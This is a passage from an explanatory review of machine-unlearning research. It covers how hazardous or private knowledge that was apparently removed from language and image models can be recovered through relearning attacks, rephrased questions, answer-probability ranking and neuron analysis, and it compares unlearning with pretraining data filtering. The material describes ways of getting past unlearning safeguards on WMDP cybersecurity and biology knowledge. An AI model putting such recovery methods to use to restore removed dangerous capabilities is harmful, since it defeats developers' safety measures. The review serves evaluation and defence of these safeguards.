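In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on a later model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows their results for RMU, with accuracy in per cent. The last column is the score above chance after retraining divided by the original score above chance.

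| Facts | Original model | After RMU | After retraining on T | Share of knowledge back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 91% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 91% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 64% |

These shares may overstate recovery, because Xiao and colleagues give the original model's accuracy only before retraining, and retraining might have improved it. The biology result is easier to reconcile with RMU having removed some facts. But in that run RMU lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 45.5%, a far larger drop than Deeb and Roger's 5% limit would normally allow.

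The test can also give low recovery for pretrained facts. With the most resistant combination of newer techniques (discussed in a later section), Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy on Years was 25.9% after unlearning and only 30.9% after retraining. High recovery after retraining on T, as seen with RMU, therefore depends on the unlearning method.

### Why damage and recovery may go together

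Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that Deeb and Roger found such high recovery because they tolerated too much collateral damage. In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang marked the point where the model's loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. Later retraining on other facts mostly did not undo forgetting from before this point, but it could undo forgetting from after it.

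One proposed explanation for why held-out facts come back is that many facts share representations. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" by removing that fact or by damaging the model's general representation of capitals. Judging by the similarity of the weight updates for the two facts, unlearning this one in a small Llama model would also weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. An attacker who retrains the model on other capitals repairs the shared representation, which also restores Paris. On this account, shared representations explain both why unlearning damages related facts and why it doesn't last.

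The explanation fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning on questions about other authors revived forgotten names. The 0.1% threshold is less well supported, because Sondej and Yang chose it by trial and error as the highest value for which the pattern held. Their comparison with Deeb and Roger is also only approximate, since Deeb and Roger's 5% limit applied to accuracy, not loss.

Even if Sondej and Yang are right, stopping earlier would not have helped the established methods. When they stopped gradient difference and another method, Circuit Breakers, at the 0.1% threshold, accuracy on the target fell by at most one point. Almost all the forgetting from those methods came later, in the phase that retraining can reverse.

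### Birthdays that did not come back

Retraining recovered far less knowledge of the invented birthdays. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer, but still high for RMU. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate of about 25%, so little of the knowledge returned with the first two methods.

To check whether T and V were independent in this dataset, Deeb and Roger took a Llama model that had never learned any of the birthdays and retrained it on T. Its accuracy on V never exceeded 31.2%. That is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is the highest of many noisy measurements, so T evidently taught the model very little about V.

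In the first version of the experiment, retraining had the opposite result and brought the forgotten birthdays back. However, a few names appeared twice in the data with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them and reran the experiment, and most of the recovery disappeared. It is not obvious why a few duplicates had such a large effect.

A low recovery rate could mean that the methods removed the birthdays, or that retraining on T is bad at recovering facts of this kind. To find out which, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden, not removed. They taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, so the first half still held whatever it had learned.

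They also made the hiding selective by using other invented people's birthdays as the material to keep, so the model could not just stop answering questions about birthdays. After many attempts at unlearning, they got a model that answered 35% of the forgotten birthdays correctly and 82% of the others. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%.

The test can therefore detect hidden birthdays, at least when the changes that hide them are in the later layers. This makes removal a more plausible explanation for the low recovery in the main experiment, where unlearning could change every layer. But Deeb and Roger caution that deliberately hidden facts may behave differently from facts that an ordinary unlearning method happens to hide.

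### Why fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which unlearning can reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts, may make unlearning look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

Experiments on models that process both images and text support the same conclusion. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how models forget real people and landmarks with how they forget invented ones taught by fine-tuning. Under NPO, accuracy on the invented ones dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. The gap was smaller on average across eight methods, some of which hardly worked or badly damaged the model.

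*PULSE* (2025) found that unlearning fine-tuned knowledge reduced a model's general ability by about 10% at most, while unlearning pretrained knowledge reduced it by more than 90%.

Chew and colleagues offer a simple mathematical reason. For a fact taught by fine-tuning, the model's earlier weights are a harmless solution, because they lack the fact and still hold everything from pretraining. No such earlier weights are available for a fact learned in pretraining, so unlearning has to find new ones.

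Suppose the score on the target must fall by γ, and that moving the weights a distance of one can lower it by at most K. The weights must then move at least γ/K. Chew and colleagues assume that moving a distance d from the pretrained weights lowers the score on other knowledge by at least μd²/2, apart from a possible gain of at most ε₀d. The loss of other knowledge is then at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

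which is positive if ε₀ is small enough. If ε₀ is zero, doubling the required amount of forgetting makes this minimum loss four times as large.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every movement away from the pretrained weights harms other knowledge. Chew and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it already includes most of the entanglement that the argument is meant to explain. The argument about fine-tuned facts doesn't rely on this assumption, but it shows only that a harmless solution exists, not that gradient ascent or NPO will find it.

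The fine-tuned facts in these comparisons are also invented as well as learned recently, so the effects of the two differences can't be separated. A random birthday has no connection to anything else the model knows, while a real landmark appears in many contexts. A developer could test the effects separately by mixing invented facts into the pretraining text and checking whether they are as hard to remove as real ones.

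Facts taught by fine-tuning can also survive unlearning. RMU left most of the birthdays recoverable, and in the TOFU experiments by Yoon and colleagues, forgotten authors' names returned after unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO. Deeb and Roger used only one fine-tuned dataset, so the difference they found between fine-tuned and pretrained facts is weak evidence of a general rule, though it is a good reason to test methods on pretrained facts.

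### When training on some answers helps with others

The recovery rate is valid only if T carries no information about V. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, show that this condition can fail even for invented people. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU and had never learned the biographies, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly.

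The model must have learned patterns in the questions that helped it choose the right options. Sondej and Yang found a likely example in WMDP's cybersecurity questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest. A model could learn from T to prefer long answers and then do better on V without recovering any facts.

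Such patterns let a model with no knowledge of the facts score above 25%, so subtracting 25 points for guessing is not enough. For the birthdays, Deeb and Roger measured this baseline directly, at 31.2%. They could not do so for the real facts because they had no Llama model that didn't know them. These patterns could explain part of the recovery on WMDP, but it would be surprising if they explained most of the recovery on Years, where all four options are years and none is longer than the others.

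Feng and colleagues also found that measured recovery depends on the scoring method. After fine-tuning, unlearned models chose the right letter on WMDP's biology questions about as often as the original model. But models unlearned with NPO recovered less when the test compared the probabilities of the full answers. Such a model may be less useful to an attacker who needs it to write the answer out. Choosing the right letter is still enough to show that a fact remains in the weights, provided that the model couldn't have guessed it.

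### What the test cannot reach

A low recovery rate, like any failed extraction, does not prove removal. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network. Retraining on T would uncover the facts in T but leave the others hidden.

A low recovery rate may also reflect a poor search for training settings, so a low result after trying only one learning rate is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger found that methods designed to obstruct fine-tuning need an especially thorough search, which takes a lot of compute.

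Skills are even harder to test. The test works for dates because knowing when one event happened does not reveal when another did. It would not work for the ability to write code, because training a model on half of the programming tasks would improve it at the other half, whether or not unlearning had removed the skill. Deeb and Roger's filtered version of WMDP therefore leaves out skill-based questions, and their results concern only the more factual part of hazardous knowledge.

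### Facts that a model can work out again

Even a date may follow from other facts. Someone who knows that Juan Carlos succeeded Franco as head of state, and that Franco died in 1975, can work out when Juan Carlos became king. If T or the material to keep contained those facts, the model could answer correctly even after a method had erased the date.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, studied this problem with facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model might forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but still know that Arthur and Molly Weasley are their parents. The model could then infer the forgotten fact from the remaining ones, which form a supporting path. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for the same problem, covers more varied kinds of inference than a single chain of facts.

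For each of two large open models, Wang and colleagues chose 100 facts that the model knew and that had many supporting paths. They compared three forget sets. The first contained only the target facts, and the second added every supporting fact that their search had found. The third added only a minimum cut, the set of supporting facts with the lowest total model confidence that breaks every path they had found. This selection avoids facts that the model knows well. For example, the path between Ron and Ginny through Arthur has two links, and removing either one breaks it.

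They scored the result by how far unlearning had weakened the supporting paths. A path's confidence is the model's lowest confidence in any fact along it. If the model's confidence was 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.8 that he is Ginny's, the path's confidence was 0.8. If unlearning lowers the second figure to 0.4, the path scores 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the model gets either fact wrong, the path scores 1.

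The table shows the results for NPO with a retain term. The last column gives the share of nearby facts, outside the supporting paths, for which the model's answer did not change.

| Model | Forget set | Weakening of supporting paths | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |
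| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Unlearning all supporting facts broke nearly every path but badly damaged nearby knowledge, especially in Gemma. With plain gradient ascent or NPO, Gemma's scores for nearby knowledge and reasoning both fell to zero. Unlearning only the minimum cut preserved most nearby knowledge in both models. It broke most paths in Qwen but left many usable in Gemma.

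Unlearning only the targets also weakened the paths considerably, although the score does not count the targets. Some of the supporting facts may also have been targets, and collateral forgetting probably weakened others. Damage to closely related facts improves the score here, although other benchmarks count it as a fault.

However, Wang and colleagues measured whether the models still knew the supporting facts, and did not test whether the models could infer the forgotten facts from them. A model may know who the Weasley parents are and still fail to make the inference. The researchers also did not retrain the unlearned models, so the supporting facts may be only suppressed.

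Two standards of removal that give the same result for random birthdays can also give different results for facts of this kind. If a developer retrains a model without any text calling Ron and Ginny siblings, but with the text about their parents, the new model could still infer the relationship. An unlearned model that did the same would match the retrained model, but by the mutual-information standard the fact would still be in its weights. A developer who wants nobody to recover such a fact has to remove some of the harmless facts that imply it, so the stricter standard requires collateral forgetting.

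## Comparison with models that never learned the material

An unlearned model can be compared with a model that never trained on the forget set by giving both the same further training on data that contains nothing from that set. Both can improve on the test, but only the unlearned model can recover earlier learning, so any extra recovery must come from what its weights kept. Yoon and colleagues checked the forgotten authors' names in this way, and Deeb and Roger used a Llama model that had never learned the birthdays for a similar purpose.

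This comparison requires two models that differ only in their exposure to the forget set. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) argue that this is hard to arrange for language models, because nobody can identify every text that taught a model a given piece of knowledge, and because a model's answers depend on how the question is worded. They used small image classifiers instead, where the forget set is a definite list of photographs, accuracy measures the forgetting, and training a network takes about three hours.

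### Forgotten aeroplanes that came back

Siddiqui and colleagues trained a network with about 11 million weights on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The forget set was 500 aeroplane photographs, a tenth of that class. They chose the most atypical ones, which networks tend to misclassify unless trained on them. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each network on the retain set alone for ten passes at a low learning rate.

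SCRUB, random labels and Circuit Breakers all lowered accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes to around 50%, close to the score of a network retrained without those aeroplanes. (Circuit Breakers, which resembles RMU, pushes activations for forget-set examples away from their original direction and keeps activations for other examples steady.) Fine-tuning on the retain set then raised accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes to nearly 100%, although none of them was in the fine-tuning data. The retrained network stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning.

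The right target is about 50%, not zero, because the retrained network learned enough from the 4,500 other aeroplanes to recognise about half of the odd ones. A network that scored zero would be worse at these photographs than one that had never been trained on them.

The experiment depends on using atypical images. When the forget set held typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes, the retrained network recognised nearly all of them before any fine-tuning, so the same result from an unlearned network would not show what it had kept.

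All the forgotten images in this test were aeroplanes, so a network could also have scored 100% by answering "aeroplane" too readily. Siddiqui and colleagues ruled this out by repeating the experiment with 500 atypical images from all ten classes. Many of the unlearned networks again returned to nearly 100% accuracy, while the retrained network's accuracy stayed very low.

They also added 10 or 100 of the forgotten images to the fine-tuning data and tested the networks on the rest. The retrained network improved slightly when the forgotten images were all aeroplanes, so some unusual aeroplanes do help with others, but it did not improve when the images came from all classes. This experiment directly measures whether the known part of the forget set carries information about the held-out part, whereas Deeb and Roger had to assume for their real-world facts that it does not.

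Fine-tuning on new photographs recovered the forgotten ones less well than fine-tuning on the retain set. This is plausibly because the original weights fitted the retained and forgotten images together, so training that restores the exact fit to the retained images would tend to move the model back towards those weights. New photographs would guide it there less precisely.

A standard privacy check, membership inference, would have missed all this. It is meant to distinguish forgotten images from images the network never saw, here by looking at the loss on each. The check was right 52.2% of the time for the retrained network and 51.6% for SCRUB, where guessing would be right half the time, so by this measure SCRUB had removed the images as well as retraining had. Random labels did much worse. The check was right 94.8% of the time for that method, presumably because it had left the network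 unusually unsure about the forgotten images. Siddiqui and colleagues used a simple version of the check, and a stronger one might have found a difference between SCRUB and retraining.

### Distance from the original weights

Some methods resisted relearning much better than others, and Siddiqui and colleagues looked for the reason in the weights. They measured how far each method had moved the network:

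distance = √(sum over all weights of (new weight − original weight)²)

The methods that failed had moved the weights only a little, and those that moved them further were generally more resistant. This fits what Zhang, Xia and colleagues call shallow forgetting, in which the knowledge is still available at nearby weights.

A second test follows the straight path between two networks. It mixes their weights,

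(1 − t) · original weights + t · new weights

and measures accuracy as t goes from 0 to 1. Between the original and the retrained network, accuracy collapses on the way, although both ends are good. Between the original network and the one unlearned with SCRUB there is no such barrier. A network with no barrier in its way can slide back towards the original weights with every intermediate version working well, so ordinary fine-tuning has an easy route.

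These results suggested methods that force the network away from its original weights. The simplest, Weight Distortion, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then repairs the network by training it on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. A third method, CBFT, tries to create a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint of the straight path.

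Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning far better than the older methods. CBFT created a large barrier but moved the weights only a short way, and it was less effective on CIFAR-10. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that how far the weights move predicts resistance to relearning better than a barrier does. TAR, a method built to block fine-tuning in language models, added no resistance.

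The table compares Weight Distortion with continued training on the retain set at ten times the original weight decay, an older method that also moves the weights. All figures except those in the last column are percentages for the atypical aeroplanes in CIFAR-10.

| Method and number of passes | Forgotten images after unlearning | Forgotten images after fine-tuning on the retain set | New images after the same fine-tuning |
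|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |
| Weight decay, 10 | 94.5 | 99.3 | 93.4 |
| Weight decay, 100 | 41.8 | 66.1 | 92.8 |
| Weight Distortion, 1 | 43.5 | 61.1 | 90.1 |
| Weight Distortion, 10 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 89.9 |
| Weight Distortion, 100 | 45.8 | 58.6 | 89.6 |

Weight Distortion's main advantage is speed. A hundred passes of unlearning took about two and a half hours, nearly as long as training the network from scratch, so a method that needs all of them saves very little time. Weight Distortion resisted relearning after a single pass. But it lowered accuracy on new images by about three points, and across all the methods, the most resistant ones had the lowest accuracy.

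Even Weight Distortion did not match retraining. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on the forgotten images was about ten points above the retrained network's, so its weights probably still carried some trace of them. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the gap was 15 points (78.9% against 63.5%). Weight Dist Reg came closer to the retrained network, at 73.9%, while SCRUB reached 93.4%. But when Siddiqui and colleagues reused the smaller network's settings on a larger one, Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable to relearning.

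Moving a network's weights a long distance does not by itself remove information. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. Shuffling thousands of neurons this way would move the weights far, and usually put a loss barrier on the straight path between the original and new weights, without removing anything. Fine-tuning would then work just as well as on the original network.

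Adding noise to the weights destroys information. If the noise is independent of the forgotten data, it can only lower the mutual information between the weights and those data, and later training on unrelated data can't raise it again. Weight Dist Reg has no such guarantee. Its large distances may accompany removal in these experiments, but another method could increase distance without removing anything, so a developer who used distance as a test of removal could be badly misled.

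### Relearning a class without any data

The control matters even more when the forget set is a whole class. A network never trained on horses may still produce distinctive activations for them, because it has learned about legs, fur and grass from images of other animals. It would then need very little training to recognise horses. An unlearned network that relearns them just as quickly may have kept nothing specific to horses.

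Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested this without using any images for relearning. They froze the part of the network that turns an image into activations and trained only the last layer, which turns activations into class scores. For training data, they used random vectors in place of activations and classified them with the unlearned network. When the network confidently assigned a vector to a retained class, they kept that label. They labeled the vectors with the least confident predictions as the forgotten class. They used real photographs only to measure the result.

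It may seem strange that random vectors could teach a network anything about real images. Write s for the average of the vectors labelled as the forgotten class, and e for the average activation that real images of this class produce. Training the last layer on the random vectors moves its weights for the forgotten class roughly along s. Dehghani and colleagues show that one such step increases the average lead of the forgotten class over a retained class on real images if

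⟨s, e⟩ + r > 0

where r is an approximation error. The random vectors don't have to look like real activations. They only have to point, on average, slightly in the same direction. The condition covers one step, and only the part of the update that comes from these vectors, so it doesn't guarantee that the class will return.

The relearning score rises as a network recovers the forgotten class and falls if it loses accuracy on the others. Dehghani and colleagues subtract the score of a network retrained without the class and put through the same relearning procedure. They tested three types of network on three photograph datasets. Several leading unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than the retrained network did.

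Part of what looks like suppressed knowledge in this kind of test is a general ability to tell things apart, which a model retrained without the class also has. For the methods that exceeded this retrained reference, the excess is good evidence that the network kept some knowledge of the class. For the other methods, an attack that changed more than the last layer might still recover some.

### What a retrained language model would answer

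Results from image models may not carry over to language models. The networks were small, each forgotten item was a single picture with a single label, and the test used pictures that a network has to memorise. A fact in a language model usually comes from many texts and is linked to many other facts. Compressing a model by storing its weights with fewer digits also did not revive the forgotten images in Siddiqui and colleagues' networks, but it can revive forgotten text in language models.

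TOFU allows the closest comparison, because its authors are invented and retraining therefore takes little compute. As with the aeroplanes, the retrained model's results show that the lowest possible score isn't the right target. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities a retrained Llama-2-7B gives to the true answers about the forgotten authors vary widely between questions, depending on how well the retained data explain each answer.

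Lu and colleagues scored three models' responses to a question about which book by the invented author Edward Patrick Sullivan most clearly shows that his father was a radiologist. The original model gave the right title, *Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle*, the retrained model made one up, *The X-Ray of Shadows*, and a collapsed model repeated the word "keen". The log-probabilities of these responses under the original model were −0.007, −1.0 and −1.5, respectively. A developer who chose the response with the lowest score would therefore pick the collapsed model's repetition over the retrained model's answer.

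This variation also matters for relearning. A small improvement after fine-tuning is no sign of retained knowledge if a retrained model already assigns the answer a fairly high probability. The same improvement would be suspicious for an answer that the retained data don't help predict. The names that came back in Yoon and colleagues' test are answers of this kind, since the retrained model never produced any of them.

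### Pretraining without the hazardous text

TOFU's retrained models leave out only the fine-tuning on invented authors. Testing how a language model behaves when its pretraining never included a subject requires repeating the pretraining, which few can afford. Lu and colleagues cite a cost of more than $100 million for training GPT-4.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full text and some without documents related to dangerous biology. To find those documents, they had a larger model list key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. A milder version used a classifier in the last phase to restore harmless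 scientific documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues also made the test harder to pass by guessing. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each full answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models scored at chance level on this second test.

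In the cleanest comparison, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not rise, but the protection quickly failed in models that had been trained on the unfiltered data and then undergone circuit breaking. The articles contained none of the answers, so the circuit-broken models must have retained them. This matches the aeroplane result, but in a language model and with knowledge from pretraining.

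O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous-biology papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. These papers contain the knowledge that the filtered models lack, so the test measures how long the models take to learn it. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end. By the team's estimate, they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards added after pretraining, most of which fail within a few hundred steps. *Beyond Data Filtering* also found its filtered model more resistant than the one unlearned with RMU.

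Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that assembling WMDP's papers and questions cost over $200,000.

O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the hazardous papers so that the biology in them was wrong, hoping that false beliefs would protect the filtered models further. Training on these documents often raised the models' scores instead. The models had hardly any hazardous knowledge to recover, and the documents were meant to contain no correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the recovery that Hu, Fu and colleagues saw on WMDP after training on general biology could also come from exploiting such patterns rather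 than from regaining knowledge.

Filtered models also differ from suppressed ones in how they handle text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as expected of models that lack the facts but can still read. When the filtered models also underwent circuit breaking, they often failed even though the abstract contained the answer. Circuit breaking therefore blocks the use of hazardous text even when the prompt supplies it.

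This blocking is useful to a developer because filtering alone offers no protection once somebody supplies the information. However, none of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

The filtered models are an imperfect reference. A list of terms misses some relevant documents and catches many harmless ones. The models were small, and training stopped once the unfiltered model scored 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so stronger models might infer more from what remained. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated ability, but they left virology out of their general-knowledge scores because it overlaps heavily with WMDP. So those scores don't show how much of the virology that RMU destroyed would also be missing from a model that had never read the papers.

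### When the ability survives without the text

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents but fails for broad tendencies such as toxic language. Practical skills may also be hard to filter out, because a model can build them from many harmless parts.

Hacking appears to be such a skill. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI cut security-related material from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights publicly. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had not set out to teach the model to hack. The ability had developed during training from security content in the general data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

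Moonshot compared two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Training without the security material therefore produced a gain of 47.7 points, about five sixths of the 57.2 points gained with it. Most of the improvement evidently came from getting better at programming and at long tasks in general.

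This was not a clean test of a model that had never learned the material. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with further training, and K3 could already hack to some extent. The cuts Maier describes affected the later stages of training, so whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining was still there. A model whose data was filtered from the start might score lower, though it would be surprising if it could program this well and find no flaws in software.

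The filtered version's 81% would be the relevant baseline for unlearning. If a developer made the fully trained version unlearn the same security material, success would mean a score of about 81%, and a much lower score would probably mean that unlearning had damaged its general programming ability. If practice on harmless code later brought a low-scoring model back up to 81%, that would not be evidence that it had kept anything from the security texts. Evidence of retained knowledge would require a score above the one the filtered version reaches after the same practice.

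## What answer probabilities and neurons show without retraining

Nearly all the recoveries described so far came after further training, which can teach a model new things. For invented authors and for photographs, comparisons with retrained models show that the extra training taught little. WMDP has no such comparison, so fine-tuning may have supplied some of the hazardous knowledge that seemed to come back. Finding that knowledge in an unlearned model before any further training would show that fine-tuning did not supply it.

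In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), written in the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap looked for remaining hazardous knowledge in publicly released models that developers had unlearned on WMDP's cybersecurity material. They examined the probabilities the models gave to possible answers and the activity of individual neurons. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures for 23 unlearned models.

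### Choosing a letter or ranking the answers

The usual test takes the letter that the model finds most probable. The other way of scoring does without letters. For each option, the examiner works out how probable the model finds the full text of that answer, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer | question) = p(first token) · p(second token) · …

The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Evaluators often average the score over an answer's tokens so that long answers aren't penalized for their length.

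To choose a letter, a model has to distinguish four options, select one and match it to its label, and unlearning can disrupt any of these steps. Ranking the answer texts by probability requires only that the right one stay more probable than the wrong ones, even if all four have become very improbable. Suppose the original model gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand and each wrong answer one in a hundred thousand. If unlearning makes the right answer ten thousand times less likely and each wrong one five hundred times less likely, the right answer's probability falls to one in ten million. The model will almost never write it, but it is still five times as likely as each wrong answer.

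WMDP has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When the unlearned models answered by choosing a letter, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Shone and Dunlap ranked the full answers instead, 14 of the 23 models still put the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, 新智元 reports.

Ranking full answers by probability can detect less knowledge than scoring answer letters. Feng and colleagues found less recovery this way in models unlearned with NPO, which they fine-tuned before testing. The more sensitive method probably depends on what the unlearning disrupted, so a developer should use both.

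"Most" is also a lower bar than it seems. Suppose the original model gets half of all questions right because it knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest. A quarter of its guesses succeed, which adds a sixth of all questions and brings the total to a half. One in three of its right answers is therefore luck. Now imagine that unlearning erases everything the model knew but leaves its guessing habits, such as a preference for the most technical-sounding option. The lucky answers stay right, and guessing gets a quarter of the others, so on the questions that the original model answered correctly the score is

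1/3 + 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/2

A model that ranks the right answer first on slightly more than half of these questions may therefore have no knowledge of the subject they test. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at chance on full answers in biology, but only after the team removed questions that other models could guess. The count of 14 shows that letter scores understate how much knowledge many models have, but without a similar filtered model for cybersecurity, it cannot show how much each model kept.

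TOFU does have a reference model, which is trained only on the retain set. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* also compares probabilities, but over text that the models generate instead of a fixed list of answers. It reports that no existing method made a model match the reference, and that many methods left the model further from it than before unlearning. This is strong evidence against exact removal but weaker evidence of suppression, because a model that had lost the facts and also learned to write gibberish would be far from the reference too.

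Another way to test a model without training it is to change the questions. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found that changed questions drew out forgotten TOFU facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Plain translations into seven other languages drew out only 2.95%, by a different measure. The high rates come from 40 questions about two authors, put to one small model and scored by an automated judge that agreed with a human in seven of ten cases. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. A model that had never learned the facts would therefore also score above zero, but the study does not report that rate for comparison.

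### What a neuron adds to an answer

Interventions inside the network give better evidence than the ranking alone. To follow them, it helps to know what a neuron does. As a language model processes a token, it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The neurons that Shone and Dunlap studied each contribute one fixed list of numbers, w, multiplied by the neuron's activation, a, on that text:

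new stream = old stream + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. A neuron's fixed list therefore determines which tokens it can make more or less likely, and its activation determines by how much.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely. Silencing this neuron to make the model forget the hacking tool might also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel, which would be a small case of collateral forgetting with an identifiable cause.

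Single facts depend on many neurons. According to 新智元, Shone and Dunlap had to intervene on between 44 and 273 neurons to dislodge a fact, for 15 of the 18 facts they tried. As they disabled more neurons, the probability of the right answer's first token fell gradually. When they did this for the fact that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead. This is a useful control for the probability measurements because it shows that they detect a loss when someone disables the neurons that produce an answer.

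Unlearning can lower an answer's score either by reducing the contribution of the neurons that favour it or by increasing the contribution of those that count against it. Suppose the neurons in favour add 12 to the score and those against subtract 2, for a total of 10. If unlearning reduces the 12 to 3, the total drops to 1. If it leaves the 12 alone and raises the 2 to 11, the total is also 1. The two models give the answer the same score, but the second still contains everything that produced the answer.

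*Erase or Hide?* (2025) measured loss of support for a target fact separately from new opposition to it, by estimating how much each neuron throughout the network raises or lowers the fact's probability. Widely used unlearning methods tended to create new effects that lower the probability, while leaving the neurons that supported the fact largely unchanged. These estimates are less direct evidence than an experiment that changes the neurons and measures the effect on the answer, because they depend on how the attribution method divides credit among parts that work together.

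Preserving related knowledge may push an unlearning method towards suppressing the target knowledge instead of removing it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows why in a small network that must represent many features with fewer numbers, so the features overlap. A linear edit that deletes the direction for feature B also deletes feature A, but the network's nonlinear output can suppress B while keeping A.

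In the simplest version, the network stores a single internal number, h = a − b, where a and b are the strengths of features A and B, each between 0 and 1 and rarely present together. Its output for A is max(0, h), and its output for B is max(0, −h). Setting h to zero removes both. Changing the second output to max(0, −h − 1) keeps it at zero and leaves the output for A unchanged, but h still turns negative whenever B is present, so deleting the "− 1" restores B.

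If the knowledge inside language models overlaps in this way, requiring neighbouring knowledge to stay intact makes hiding knowledge easier than removing it. *Hidden not Deleted* also sensibly counts something as a recovery only if the restored output distinguishes inputs that contain B from those that don't, since anyone can make an output larger on every input.

### A disturbance set off by cybersecurity text

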